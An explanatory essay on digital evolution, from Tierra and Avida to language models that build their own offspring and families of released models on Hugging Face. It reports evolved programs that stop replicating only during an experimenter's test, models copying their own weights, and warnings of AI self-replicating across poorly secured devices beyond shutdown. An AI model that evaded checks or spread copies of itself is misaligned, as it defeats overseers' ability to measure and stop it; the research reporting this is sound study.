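Some descendants lost the copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites were shorter than their hosts, so they took less time to copy. Like viruses, they are scaffolded reproducers. Their fitness can exceed the host's where hosts are common, but it is zero where there are none. Some hosts then evolved immunity to the parasites, and "hyper-parasites" evolved that took over the parasites' processor time. These interactions appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing, although Ray had expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened.

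In Avida, programs live on a grid of fixed size. Once the grid is full, each new program replaces another. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) notes that the replaced program is chosen at random, which contributes to drift. Programs can also get extra processor time by performing calculations, chosen by the experimenter, on numbers that the environment supplies. The extra time only makes them run faster, so a program that performed every calculation correctly but could not copy itself would have a fitness of zero.

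Complex traits can evolve under these conditions. Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded programs for performing a series of calculations, the hardest of which was determining whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half of their populations evolved this ability, each in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In two cases, a mutation halved the program's fitness, but a later mutation combined with it to complete the function. The ability to compare the numbers spread because it sped up replication, so it is an adaptation.

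### Ofria's test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates. Lineages can do well under such conditions because they replicate quickly or because mutations do them little harm. Ofria was interested in the second effect, so he tried to prevent any increase in replication speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

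Replication rates held steady at first but later began to rise. Ofria found that he had been giving every mutant in the test environment the same input numbers. Programs had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate, but in the main environment they replicated faster than their parents.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising, because variants evolved that performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time. Suppose a hundred mutants each have a 50% chance of performing a calculation that would speed them up. About fifty will not perform it during the test, and will survive. If all hundred always performed it, the system would delete every one. The system tested only new mutants, so it never tested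 exact copies of the survivors. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and, as the population ran, deleting any program that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

Lehman and colleagues compare the first response to "playing dead" in front of a predator. Mutation and selection are enough to explain the response, without any intent to deceive. Mutations produced programs that reacted to inputs in many ways, and a few happened to stop copying when they received the test's numbers. The system deleted fast replicators that lacked this reaction and spared those that had it, and the survivors' offspring inherited it.

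None of these programs had to learn to pause. A program that failed the test was deleted, so it could not learn from failing, and the programs that passed already had the pause in their instructions when they first ran. They also did not need a goal of surviving, since an instruction to stop on certain inputs works even if nothing in the program represents deletion. The pause was an adaptation to the experimenter's policy. Ofria meant to select against fast replication, but his policy selected against it only during the test, and mutations could produce programs that paused during the test and replicated fast the rest of the time.

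Ofria co-wrote the paper, so the account is first-hand, but it is an anecdote that doesn't give the number of runs or list the evolved programs. It is also one of 32 stories that the organisers chose from 90 submissions because they were surprising. It is good evidence that selection can produce such a response, but little evidence of how often it does. Rainey (2023) retells the episode as a warning about self-replicating AI, but stresses that digital organisms are far simpler than current AI systems. His version ends with the variants that hedged and omits the final fix, which worked.

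### Self-copying from random bytes

Tierra and Avida start with an ancestor program written by a person. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a minimal language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 byte values are commands, and two of these copy a single byte from one position to another. In each round the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result and cuts it in half again. Instructions and data share memory, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. The system has no built-in step that scores programs or copies them whole.

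When self-copying programs take over, the soup becomes repetitive and a computer can compress it much further. Such a takeover occurred within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. To find out whether the replicators had been present from the start, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds, and only 3 showed a takeover. When they added one hand-written replicator at the start, 22% of runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds. The replicator failed to take over in the other runs partly because a partner could overwrite it before it had spread. With no random mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, about half of the long runs still showed a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

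*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, revises this conclusion. The researchers built a detector that recognises individual replicators, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million tested programs on average, compared with 29 million when programs were generated completely at random. But random generation took only 450,000 programs when half of the bytes were commands, and 94,000 after a further adjustment. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but a replicator needs it to spread, because it can leave descendants only by overwriting other programs. A replicator can appear by pure luck, and selection begins only when it and its variants start to leave different numbers of copies.

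Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also found that replicators arose in programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, but never in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write by hand took 60 bytes. They suspect that replicators rarely arise by chance in languages where even the simplest one is long.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) also gave the programs a task. They spread 524,288 random Z80 programs, each 32 bytes long, over 32 grids. Each grid had its own formula to calculate, such as n² + n. Before a program could interact with a partner, the system tested it on three inputs. A program that failed had a 30% chance of interacting. One that passed had a chance of up to 100%, minus a penalty for each step it had used. Passing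 the test did not copy a program, so self-copying programs eventually overwrote even programs that passed but could not copy themselves.

Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve formulas. The first successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, using a chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. This left no room for calculation, so the number of solved formulas fell as these replicators spread. Later replicators needed only a few bytes for copying because they used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. Mutations broke them less often, and the spare bytes could hold code for the formula. In terms of the Price equation, they lost less in transmission, and those that solved the formula also gained from selection. They eventually took over even when there were no formulas to solve, but they did so much sooner when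 there were. When Cicala and colleagues disabled the block-copying instructions, replicators with their own copying loop evolved instead. The experiment supports the earlier suggestion that reliable copying can itself evolve.

Cicala and colleagues also found a response similar to the one in Ofria's experiment. During the test, one of the processor's registers stores the input, a number that is non-zero 15 times out of 16. The same register starts at zero during an interaction. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to use this difference to stop early only in the test. Some lineages skipped their copying code there, because copying during the test takes 32 to 46 steps and produces no offspring. At the standard penalty, saving 46 steps raises the chance of an interaction by less than three percentage points. Unlike Ofria's anecdote, this result comes with listings that show, instruction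 by instruction, how the evolved programs distinguish the test from an interaction.

The tasks were all simple and of one kind, and the 32-byte limit restricted how complex a solution could become. Only 4% to 7% of runs solved any given cubic formula. When Cicala and colleagues isolated the grids from one another, the programs solved nothing harder than linear formulas. All three studies come largely from one team at Google.

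### Whether a built world counts

One might object that the experimenter, not evolution, is responsible for these results, because the experimenter wrote the virtual machine, set the mutation rate and decided what earns processor time. The virtual machine also provides much of the copying machinery. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such systems with the self-replicating patterns that von Neumann and Christopher Langton designed on grids of cells. Those grids have comparatively simple rules, and the pattern contains the machinery that builds its offspring.

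Every organism depends on an environment it did not make. A bacterium needs a supply of energy and raw materials, and chemical laws under which DNA can be copied. Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, that beyond a few mechanisms he had predefined only "the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in". Organisms elsewhere also die and make room for others, though the reaper that removes programs in Tierra may look like interference. Spiegelman's RNA had fitness even though people supplied the enzyme that copied it. In Tierra, heritable differences among the programs affect how many descendants they leave, and parasites succeeded without Ray having to write one.

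The evolution in these systems is real, not just simulated. When a program in Avida copies its instructions into new memory, a second copy of the program now exists, whereas a weather model makes no rain. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) therefore calls Avida an instantiation of Darwinian evolution and not a simulation of it.

The amount of machinery the experimenter supplies affects what evolves. Cicala and colleagues ran a version in which the system copied programs perfectly, so the programs no longer needed copying code. They solved harder formulas more often, and any given cubic formula was solved in 21% to 31% of runs. The programs were now scaffolded reproducers, but they still had fitness because they varied by mutation and left different numbers of descendants.

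The objection is stronger against generalising from these worlds to others. Ray chose instructions that tolerate errors, and Rasmussen's programs, which lacked such instructions, died out. An organism from Tierra or Avida also has fitness only inside a virtual machine that can run it. On a computer without such a virtual machine, its instructions are an inert file, and its expected number of offspring by its own copying is zero.

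## Language models that build their own offspring

A digital organism copies itself by reading its own instructions from memory. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, cannot ordinarily do this, because it has no access to its own weights. It takes in text and estimates how likely each possible next character or word fragment is. A separate routine picks one at random according to those estimates, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so the system outputs only text. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether such a system can reproduce and evolve.

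### A text that is run and then learned

The method follows von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, with one description serving as both instructions and template. Here the description is a text of 1,791 bytes (roughly, characters) that is also a program in the language Python. Hintze calls it the genome. A generation proceeds as follows:

1. The environment, a fixed program called the box, runs the genome in an empty folder. The genome writes a second program, the trainer.
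2. The trainer sets up a new network and trains it on the genome until the network has more or less memorised it.
3. The box gives the trained network the prompt "Let there be life!" and draws bytes from it one at a time. The resulting text is the offspring's genome, and the box starts again with that.

Only the genome passes from parent to offspring. The box stops each organism from reading its parent's files, so the child has to acquire new weights through training, much as an animal has to grow its own body.

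Mutations come from the random draw. Even a network that has nearly memorised the genome gives wrong bytes a small probability, and these probabilities add up over 1,791 bytes. The box fixes how random the draw is, but a lineage can change how firmly its networks learn the text.

### Three generations and a harmless mistake

Hintze first followed one lineage for three generations and drew 20 offspring from each network. In the three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the offspring were exact copies of the parent's genome, and each generation included offspring that could reproduce. If errors are equally likely at every position, 43 exact copies out of 60 imply an error rate of about one byte in 5,400. None of the altered copies could reproduce, because almost any change to such a short program breaks it. One of them saved its trained network under a misspelt file name, so the box couldn't find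 it.

We can't observe heredity in mutants that die without offspring. Hintze therefore added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores when it runs a program. In one copy, "ever" became "evs." in a comment. All 20 offspring of that mutant had the same change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them. The descendants inherited a change in their parent, whereas a dented car does not pass on its dent.

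### Selection for copies that work

To test whether selection could improve such a system, Hintze needed a less accurate copier with more room for harmless variation. The new genome trained a network of about 27,000 weights and included 48 short lines of arithmetic, called genes, which together determined settings such as the width of the network and the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made in training. Damage to a gene line only moved a setting up or down and could not crash the program. About 5.5% of this ancestor's offspring were exact copies.

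A population of 100 then competed for computing power. Each organism received the same budget, used part of it for its own training, and spent the rest on offspring at a fixed price. The number of offspring was

k = ⌊(B − C)/R⌋

where B is the budget, C the cost of training and R the price of one offspring. The brackets mean rounding down, and an organism whose training used up the budget had no offspring. With B at 40 trillion arithmetic operations, C at 15.6 trillion and R at 1 trillion, the ancestor had 24 offspring. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew 100 of them at random for the next generation. It did not score the genomes, and a broken genome took up a place like any other.

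Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. By the same rough calculation as before, errors fell from about one byte in 950 to one in 33,000. Two mutations account for the change. Each deleted a line break, which fused two gene lines into one meaningless line and disabled both genes. The first mutation made the network slightly wider, and the second raised its learning rate. All 88 organisms that could still reproduce in the last generation descended from an organism that had both mutations.

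The first mutation made training require more resources, so its bearer had only 21 offspring where the ancestor had 24. But 12 of the 21 were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24. The mutation spread because more of its bearer's offspring could themselves reproduce, though it would look harmful if all offspring were counted. Both mutations arose as copying errors and became common because they raised their bearers' fitness, so they are adaptations.

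In an earlier run, the experimenter's fitness function ignored whether offspring could reproduce. An organism's chance of becoming a parent depended only on how few resources it used in training. A mutant that had destroyed its genes hardly trained its network at all, so it got the highest score and was chosen in 99 of the 100 parent draws in generation 17. Its biological fitness was zero because its offspring could not replicate, and the population ended in generation 18.

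The rise to 92% comes from a single population. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of its 100 organisms could reproduce, so a few unlucky draws might have ended the experiment. A memory failure on the computer cluster had left 39 of the first 100 organisms without offspring. The result shows that selection can improve these replicators, but not how often it would.

### What happens to the parts that selection ignores

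Populations take a lot of computation to run for long, so Hintze also followed single lineages over hundreds of steps. At each step, several offspring competed and the best one replaced the parent, even if the parent was better. The criterion for winning differed between lineages, and each genome also contained material that had no effect on which offspring won.

One lineage competed on copying accurately with few operations, and its genome included an abridged short story in its comments. The operations needed per copy fell from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion, a reduction of more than 20,000-fold. Over time, words in the story lost letters ("answer" became "answe"), and two deletions shortened it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, so every later copy took fewer operations. Another lineage competed on the same criteria, but its genome contained 100 facts written as questions and answers, and its network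 had also learned to answer the questions. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines had mutated and the network answered 84 of the questions correctly.

A third genome contained a table of 64 letters that controlled a simple game-playing agent. The agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Among offspring that could reproduce, the agent's score determined which continued the lineage. The score rose from 0.475, about what a random table achieves, to a perfect 1.0 at step 107. To make this possible, the trainer trained the network to make uncertain predictions about the table, so that each offspring differed from its parent in about four of the 64 letters while the rest of the genome stayed mostly intact. A conventional program that directly mutated the table improved it about as fast as the language model did.

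Parts of the same genome that did not affect the score got worse. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed for copying, and another at step 97 damaged the mutation code itself, which could no longer produce three of the twelve letters. In the Price equation, such features have little or no covariance with fitness, so only the transmission term is left and copying errors accumulate. If a lineage of AI systems ever evolved without human maintenance, any safeguard that did not affect how many copies each system left would probably deteriorate in the same way.

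### Copying the weights instead of rebuilding them

Retraining every generation is an elaborate way to reproduce. A language model can have offspring in several other ways, which differ in what the offspring inherit and in the resources needed to make a copy.

| How the model reproduces | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file exactly | All the weights | None | A file copy |
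| Training a new network on a text | The text | Errors in drawing the text | Training a tiny network |
| Copying the weights and altering a few | Slightly altered weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy |
| Teaching a new network | The program, and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in drawing the text | Days of computing |

Copying the weight file exactly uses the fewest resources and is the most faithful method, but because the copies are exact, it produces no evolution. Every offspring has the same weights as its parent, so the transmission term in the Price equation is zero. If the whole population is identical, the selection term is also zero, because there is no variation for fitness to covary with. Two different models that both copied themselves exactly could still compete, and one might displace the other, but once only one type remained, selection would have no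 new variants to act on. An exact copier can therefore have very high fitness without its lineage ever acquiring an adaptation.

Hintze tried to add the missing variation by making small random changes to the weights as they were copied. The weights were the genome, and the text they produced was a program that copied them into a new file and altered each one with a small probability. Each network had 10,761 weights, so at the highest mutation rate tested, one in 10,000, about one weight changed per copy. The text also contained a table for the block-catching game, and each additional correct trial raised an organism's expected number of offspring by 20%. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations.

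No population came close to solving the game. The average score rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection removed them. The copying code took up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 bytes, so a weight change that altered the text was more likely to damage this code than to improve the game table.

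Twelve populations at the highest rate survived differently, by ceasing to mutate their weights. In each, changes to the weights had altered two bytes of the line that was supposed to mutate them. This turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program copied its weights exactly. The change arose independently in all 12 populations and spread because exact copying protected offspring from harmful mutations. If mutations kill 10% of an ordinary variant's offspring and none of a non-mutating variant's, the non-mutating variant grows 1/0.9 times as fast each generation. After 50 generations, it has gained on the other by a factor of about 194. The ordinary variant keeps up only if one of its mutants is enough of an improvement and appears in time.

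Switching mutation off was an adaptation, but it left those lineages unable to adapt further. In 80 more populations, Hintze tried to prevent lineages from switching mutation off by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent, and all 80 died out.

### Why mutation stops in software and not in organisms

Evolution drove mutation rates down in earlier experiments with digital organisms. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) ran Avida populations for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed mutation rates. The populations adapted best at about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When the rate itself could evolve, it ended far below that value, even in populations that started above it. Clune and colleagues then had organisms with the best long-term rate compete against otherwise identical ones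 that never mutated, which won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations. Harmful mutations reduce the number of surviving offspring immediately, while useful ones may take hundreds of generations to appear.

The outcome depends on how hard improvements are to reach. On a simplified fitness landscape, where small steps steadily raised fitness, populations evolved nearly the best mutation rate. On landscapes with wide valleys, where a lineage had to lose fitness before it could gain more, the rate fell much too low. Hintze's weight-copying models had a difficult landscape, because most changes to their text broke it. The experiments therefore don't show that every self-copying model would stop mutating, since a design in which improvements were easier to reach might behave differently.

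Organisms do not reach a mutation rate of zero, and in 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why not. One reason is that proofreading and repair take energy and time, as *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* explains. Another is the drift barrier, proposed by the biologist Michael Lynch. A variant that causes only a few extra mutations does so little harm that in a small population chance affects its fate more than selection does, and it can persist. Consistent with this theory, *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that mutation rates are two to three orders of magnitude lower in single-celled organisms with huge populations than in vertebrates, although it is less clear whether the theory explains the differences among vertebrates.

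Neither obstacle does much to keep a weight-copying program mutating. Copying a file exactly is no harder than copying it with errors. The frozen populations also did not have to lower their mutation rate through many steps, each too small for selection to act on, because changing two bytes reduced it to zero.

Copying is harder for networks that must learn to do it. In an earlier, peer-reviewed paper, *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved 1,000 neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each had a 100-bit genotype, which a separate network translated into the design of its layers. Training taught each network to copy such strings and to recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy with the digits determined its expected number of offspring, and its copying errors were the mutations.

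The mutation rate fell 175-fold, from as many as 7 errors per copy to 0.04. Training time used for copying could not be used for recognising digits, but selection generally favoured more accurate copying anyway. In two cases, a variant that shifted a little training effort towards copying became common. Changes of this kind lowered the error rate by 1.8% to 13% and digit recognition by less than 0.1%. Shvartzman and Ram think that the rate might have fallen further with more time, so the experiment does not establish whether the rate has a lower limit or what that limit would be.

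### Teaching a child what the parent knows

The networks described so far learn their own genome and very little else. A commercial language model has learned from trillions of words and could not write down everything it learned in a single text. Hintze therefore tested whether a small but real language model could pass on its abilities by teaching.

The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights and which its developers had trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It was too small to write a self-replicating program, so it first had to learn one through fine-tuning. When the box ran that program, the program generated a large amount of text from the parent and trained a new network of the same design on it, starting from random weights. The child learned to match the parent's probabilities for every next token, which carry more information than the text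 alone. Its training data also included the program at regular intervals, so that the child could produce the program in turn.

The child learned the program well. After it had trained on about a billion tokens, most of its offspring programs worked and many were exact copies. It acquired much less of the parent's knowledge. Hintze measured the share it recovered on seven standard tests, dividing the child's margin over guessing by the parent's. On a four-choice test, for example, guessing scores 25%. If the parent scored 55% and the child 35%, the child would have recovered 10 points out of 30, or a third. After training on 2 billion tokens, the actual child had recovered about a third on average.

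More training would help, but nobody knows how much. The curve that best fits the test results levels off at 0.41, but a straight line fits them about as well. The difference between the child's predictions and the parent's was clearly leveling off above zero. The child retained more of the facts that the parent predicted most confidently, and it agreed with the parent less on text unlike what the parent usually writes unprompted.

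If every generation lost the same share of the margin as the first, a great-grandchild would keep about a twenty-seventh of the original margin, but Hintze measured only one generation and expects later ones to lose more. Imperfect inheritance does not rule out evolution, but the experiment had only one parent, so it cannot show whether two models with different knowledge would have children that differed in the same way.

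Computing time is the more immediate obstacle. Making the child trained on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a rented data-centre processor, or three on a high-end consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that making 100 children, each with five times as much training, would take four and a half years on one such card.

### Whether the results count as Darwinian evolution

Hintze concludes that a language model can be a Darwinian replicator, and that such a system would be alive if life is defined by the capacity for Darwinian evolution. Whatever the definition of life, one can accept that the population of 100 met Lewontin's three conditions, since heritable differences in copying accuracy affected how many working offspring its members left.

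Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model from Anthropic, wrote all of the ancestral genomes, so the ancestor did not itself evolve. Given only a description of the box, five of nine leading models wrote a genome that replicated and whose offspring also replicated, as did two of seven mid-sized models and none of eighteen others, most of them smaller. As in Tierra, what follows from a designed ancestor still counts as evolution, and nobody wrote the two mutations that spread through Hintze's population.

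However, the designer provided more than a starting point. Every mutation of the first genome was lethal, and variation became useful only after the 48 gene lines were in place. The population also started from a learning rate ten times lower than the one that had worked in the first genome, so a considerable improvement was only a mutation or two away. The experiment shows that selection can find a nearby improvement, but it provides little evidence about whether such a lineage could develop anything its designer had not prepared the way for.

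The organisms also depend heavily on the box, which runs the genome and the trainer and draws the offspring's text from the network. This makes them scaffolded reproducers, like viruses, but they still have fitness. In the population experiment, the box applied the same rules to every organism, so the outcome depended on how accurate the organisms were and how many resources they used. In the single lineages, and in the populations that mutated their weights, a score chosen by the experimenter helped determine which organisms had descendants, so those cases are more like pigeon breeding than like Tierra.

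Most of these organisms are language models only in a loose sense. They have the architecture of a language model and learn by predicting the next byte, but they memorise a single text. The lineage that became much easier to copy evolved into something closer to a digital organism than to a chatbot. Its network lost the attention layer, which lets a language model relate one piece of a text to another, and needed only a table of which byte belongs in which position.

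The study is a single-author preprint, and its code was not yet public when it appeared. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the genomes, ran the experiments and helped analyse the data, though Hintze reports reviewing all of its work. The finding that mutation switches itself off comes from 12 separate populations and agrees with the earlier Avida results, so it is better supported than the rise from 5.5% to 92%. As in Ofria's experiment, neither result required a persistence goal.

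### Models that copy their own weight files

A large language model connected to tools that carry out its commands could reproduce without training anything, by copying the file that holds its weights and starting a new instance, if it had access to that file. Hintze writes that Pan and colleagues showed this kind of copying in 2024. RepliBench, published in 2025, tests how well such systems can replicate autonomously.

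In 2026 the debate turned to whether models could do this outside a laboratory. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes self-copying tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, on several models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, found the research valuable but objected that the test environments were far easier targets than a company network with even moderate monitoring.

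On 12 October 2026, Anthropic warned that its experiments suggested small models might be months away from replicating across poorly secured internet-connected devices, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, but only in simplified tests with some security measures removed. If small models kept improving at their past rate, Anthropic expected them to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. RTTNews' *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

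Critics quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* replied that the models would be too large to move efficiently and could not gather enough computing power to run independently. Some accused the company of exaggeration. Both sides could accept the test results, since they disagree mainly about how much harder real networks are than test networks. The forecast for the end of 2026 also assumes that past progress continues.

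A model that spread in this way would have descendants, and its fitness would depend on how many machines it could reach and how long its copies kept running. Like ordinary computer viruses, it could do serious harm without evolving. Exact copies of one model would not get better at spreading from one generation to the next, although each copy might learn from its surroundings while it ran.

Selection could begin if different variants were spreading at the same time. Anthropic describes a possible swarm of different models that replicate in different ways, according to The Indian Express. The more successful variants would become more common, but this would not create new ones. For the process to continue, something would have to keep producing heritable changes without destroying the models' ability to copy themselves. Hintze suggests that a model could copy its weights and then fine-tune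 the copy on training material that is also inherited and varied. He did not test this and knows of nobody who has. Fine-tuning a copied model is already common, but people usually choose the model, the training material and which results to keep.

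## Families of released models

Developers were making modified descendants of AI models long before Hintze's experiments. Many publish these models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website that held more than three million models by 2026, as Gilestro notes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026). A typical family begins with a base model that a company trains and releases. Other developers fine-tune it, merge it with a relative by averaging the two sets of weights, or quantise it by storing its weights less precisely to save memory. They may then build on those versions or abandon them.

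### Whole models as the unit of selection

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, argues that such families can evolve by selection, and that the unit is the whole trained model. On this account, training within a single run is development, comparable to the growth of an embryo. Selection starts afterwards, when developers decide which finished models to copy, fine-tune or drop. Trained models form a Darwinian population if four conditions hold over some period:

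1. Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, training recipe or data.
2. Lineages vary because of inherited modifications.
3. The better a lineage is expected to do in deployment, the likelier developers are to copy it, keep it, fine-tune it or use it as the base for further training.
4. Success in deployment depends on how the whole model performs across the relevant tasks.

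The inherited trait in this argument is which situations a model treats as different. For example, a model that responds the same way to valid and invalid proofs misses a distinction that a mathematician needs. Training may do little to correct this, because the validity of a proof often has only a small effect on which word comes next. But if developers test finished models on mathematics and build on the best, selection between models can still favour those that make the distinction.

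Dalla Riva measures fitness by performance on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In the formal version, fitness is C − Δ, where C is a constant and Δ is the extra error from missing such distinctions. If developers choose parent models in proportion to this fitness, selection tends to lower the average Δ.

However, a benchmark score amounts to fitness only if it determines how many descendants a model leaves, which the third condition assumes. Developers may instead choose a base model because it is small, free or well documented. The condition also counts keeping a model in service, which is persistence rather than reproduction. Dalla Riva presents the argument as conditional and considers its assumptions more plausible for controlled populations of tiny models than for commercial markets. The assumptions would fail, for example, if the tasks that matter changed quickly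 or if a model's success depended strongly on which rivals were available.

### How far relatives resemble each other

Researchers can measure whether released models show heredity. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face. Developers who upload a fine-tuned model can record which model they started from, and these records form family trees. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen were its direct children, and only two of those had children of their own.

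Laufer and colleagues used each model's metadata, a structured description that includes its task, licence and languages, as a stand-in for DNA. They compared how often each term appeared in two models' metadata, giving more weight to rare terms. Related models were considerably more alike than random pairs, and their similarity generally fell with distance in the family tree.

However, two children of the same parent were on average more similar to each other than either was to the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If each child changes two of its parent's features at random, it differs from the parent in two features and from its sibling in up to four. Siblings can be more similar only if they tend to change in the same way, as when a parent supports twenty languages and both children support only English. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation in these families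 is fast and directed.

| Trait | Usual direction of change | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | From commercial or restrictive licences to permissive ones, or to copyleft ones, which generally require derivatives to stay open | 15% of children have a different licence from their parent |
| Language | From many languages to one or a few, mostly English | Most of the reduction occurs between base models and their children |
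| Documentation | Shorter, and more often generated automatically | A child's is about half as long as its parent's |
| Task | From extracting features, through translating and generating text, to classification | 23% of children have a different task from their parent |

Some developers gave a child model a looser licence than the parent's terms appear to allow. Laufer and colleagues call such trends drifts and attribute them to environmental pressures such as demand for English-language products. Biologists, however, use "drift" for changes due to chance. In the Price equation, changes between parents and their children belong to the transmission term. English-only models become more common here because developers narrow the multilingual models they fine-tune, whether or not English-only models have more descendants. Finding selection would require comparing how many children English-only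 and multilingual models have.

Metadata are also an uncertain guide to what a model inherits. The uploader chooses the licence, and changing it does not change the weights. The documentation of about 30% of derivative models contains phrases such as "automatically generated", so siblings may resemble each other partly because their makers used the same software.

The ability to process images as well as text is a better candidate for an inherited trait, because it depends on how a model is built. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, tracked it in the same records. Of the fine-tuned children of models with this ability, 65.9% also had it, compared with 0.218% of the children of text-generating models. About two thirds of the difference between the two kinds of parent reappeared in their children. Cebrian identified the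 ability from the task listed for each model, so differences in labelling may explain some of the apparent losses.

The number of children also varied greatly. When developers fine-tuned one image-and-text model to make another, they started from the same parent in 28% of cases, and from one of three parents in 49%. Cebrian compares this to a founder effect, in which a population descended from a few individuals carries whatever traits those individuals happened to have. The variation in the number of children could be due to the models' features, their publishers' reputations or early release.

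### Inheriting what a parent learned

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, so a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Biologists rejected this as an account of ordinary heredity, but it describes fine-tuning well, since any model built from a fine-tuned model's weights starts with what that model learned.

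Gilestro followed such inheritance over six generations of language models. Each model had a fixed base and an adapter, a small set of additional weights that training could change. Each child started from its parent's adapter and learned one new skill, such as answering science questions. In lineages that never merged with others, and in those that could decline to merge, accuracy on the first skill learned was 0.85 at the start and 0.88 at the end. Each child also practised on 150 examples from older skills, so the inherited weights alone may not have preserved those skills.

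Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, formalise how inherited learning affects the speed of evolution. In their mathematical model, each generation faces one of two environments, and a different action succeeds in each. The first environment occurs with probability p, and a fraction f of a lineage takes the action that suits it. Only individuals that took the successful action reproduce, so a lineage that always chose the same action would eventually die out. Long-run growth is highest when f equals p. For any other f, the growth rate falls short of the maximum by

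p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p is 0.7 and f is 0.5, the shortfall is about 0.082, so the lineage grows roughly 8% less per generation. After ten generations, it would typically be less than half the size of a lineage with the best f.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways a population can make up this shortfall after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, each lineage's f is fixed, and the population adapts only as lineages with a better f become more common. This can take arbitrarily long if those lineages are rare at first. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn from the environment and pass the improved f to their offspring, so the population does not have to wait for a rare variant to spread. In agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution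 is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution the slowest. Testing more variants always speeds up adaptation, though on hard problems the benefit approaches a ceiling. If the test measures the wrong thing, testing more variants brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner.

The ranking is a theorem about this simple population, not a measurement of real ones. Released models mostly fall between the Lamarckian and agent-directed cases because people still generate and test most variants.

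Inherited learning also makes it easier for a trait to become common without being an adaptation. If a developer fine-tunes a model on contracts and others build on the result, skill at drafting contracts becomes a heritable trait of that family, whether or not they chose the model for that skill.

### Retraining and merging

Developers also train new models on the output of older ones. Gilestro represents a model's knowledge as a set of items with different frequencies, and trains a child model on n samples of the parent's output. The child never learns an item that is missing from the sample. This is the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of drift in population genetics. Diversity, the probability that two randomly chosen items differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation. With 200 samples, it halves in about 138 generations. Real networks can lose variety much faster.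 One network that generated 30 kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses) generated only one kind after fifteen generations of retraining on its own output.

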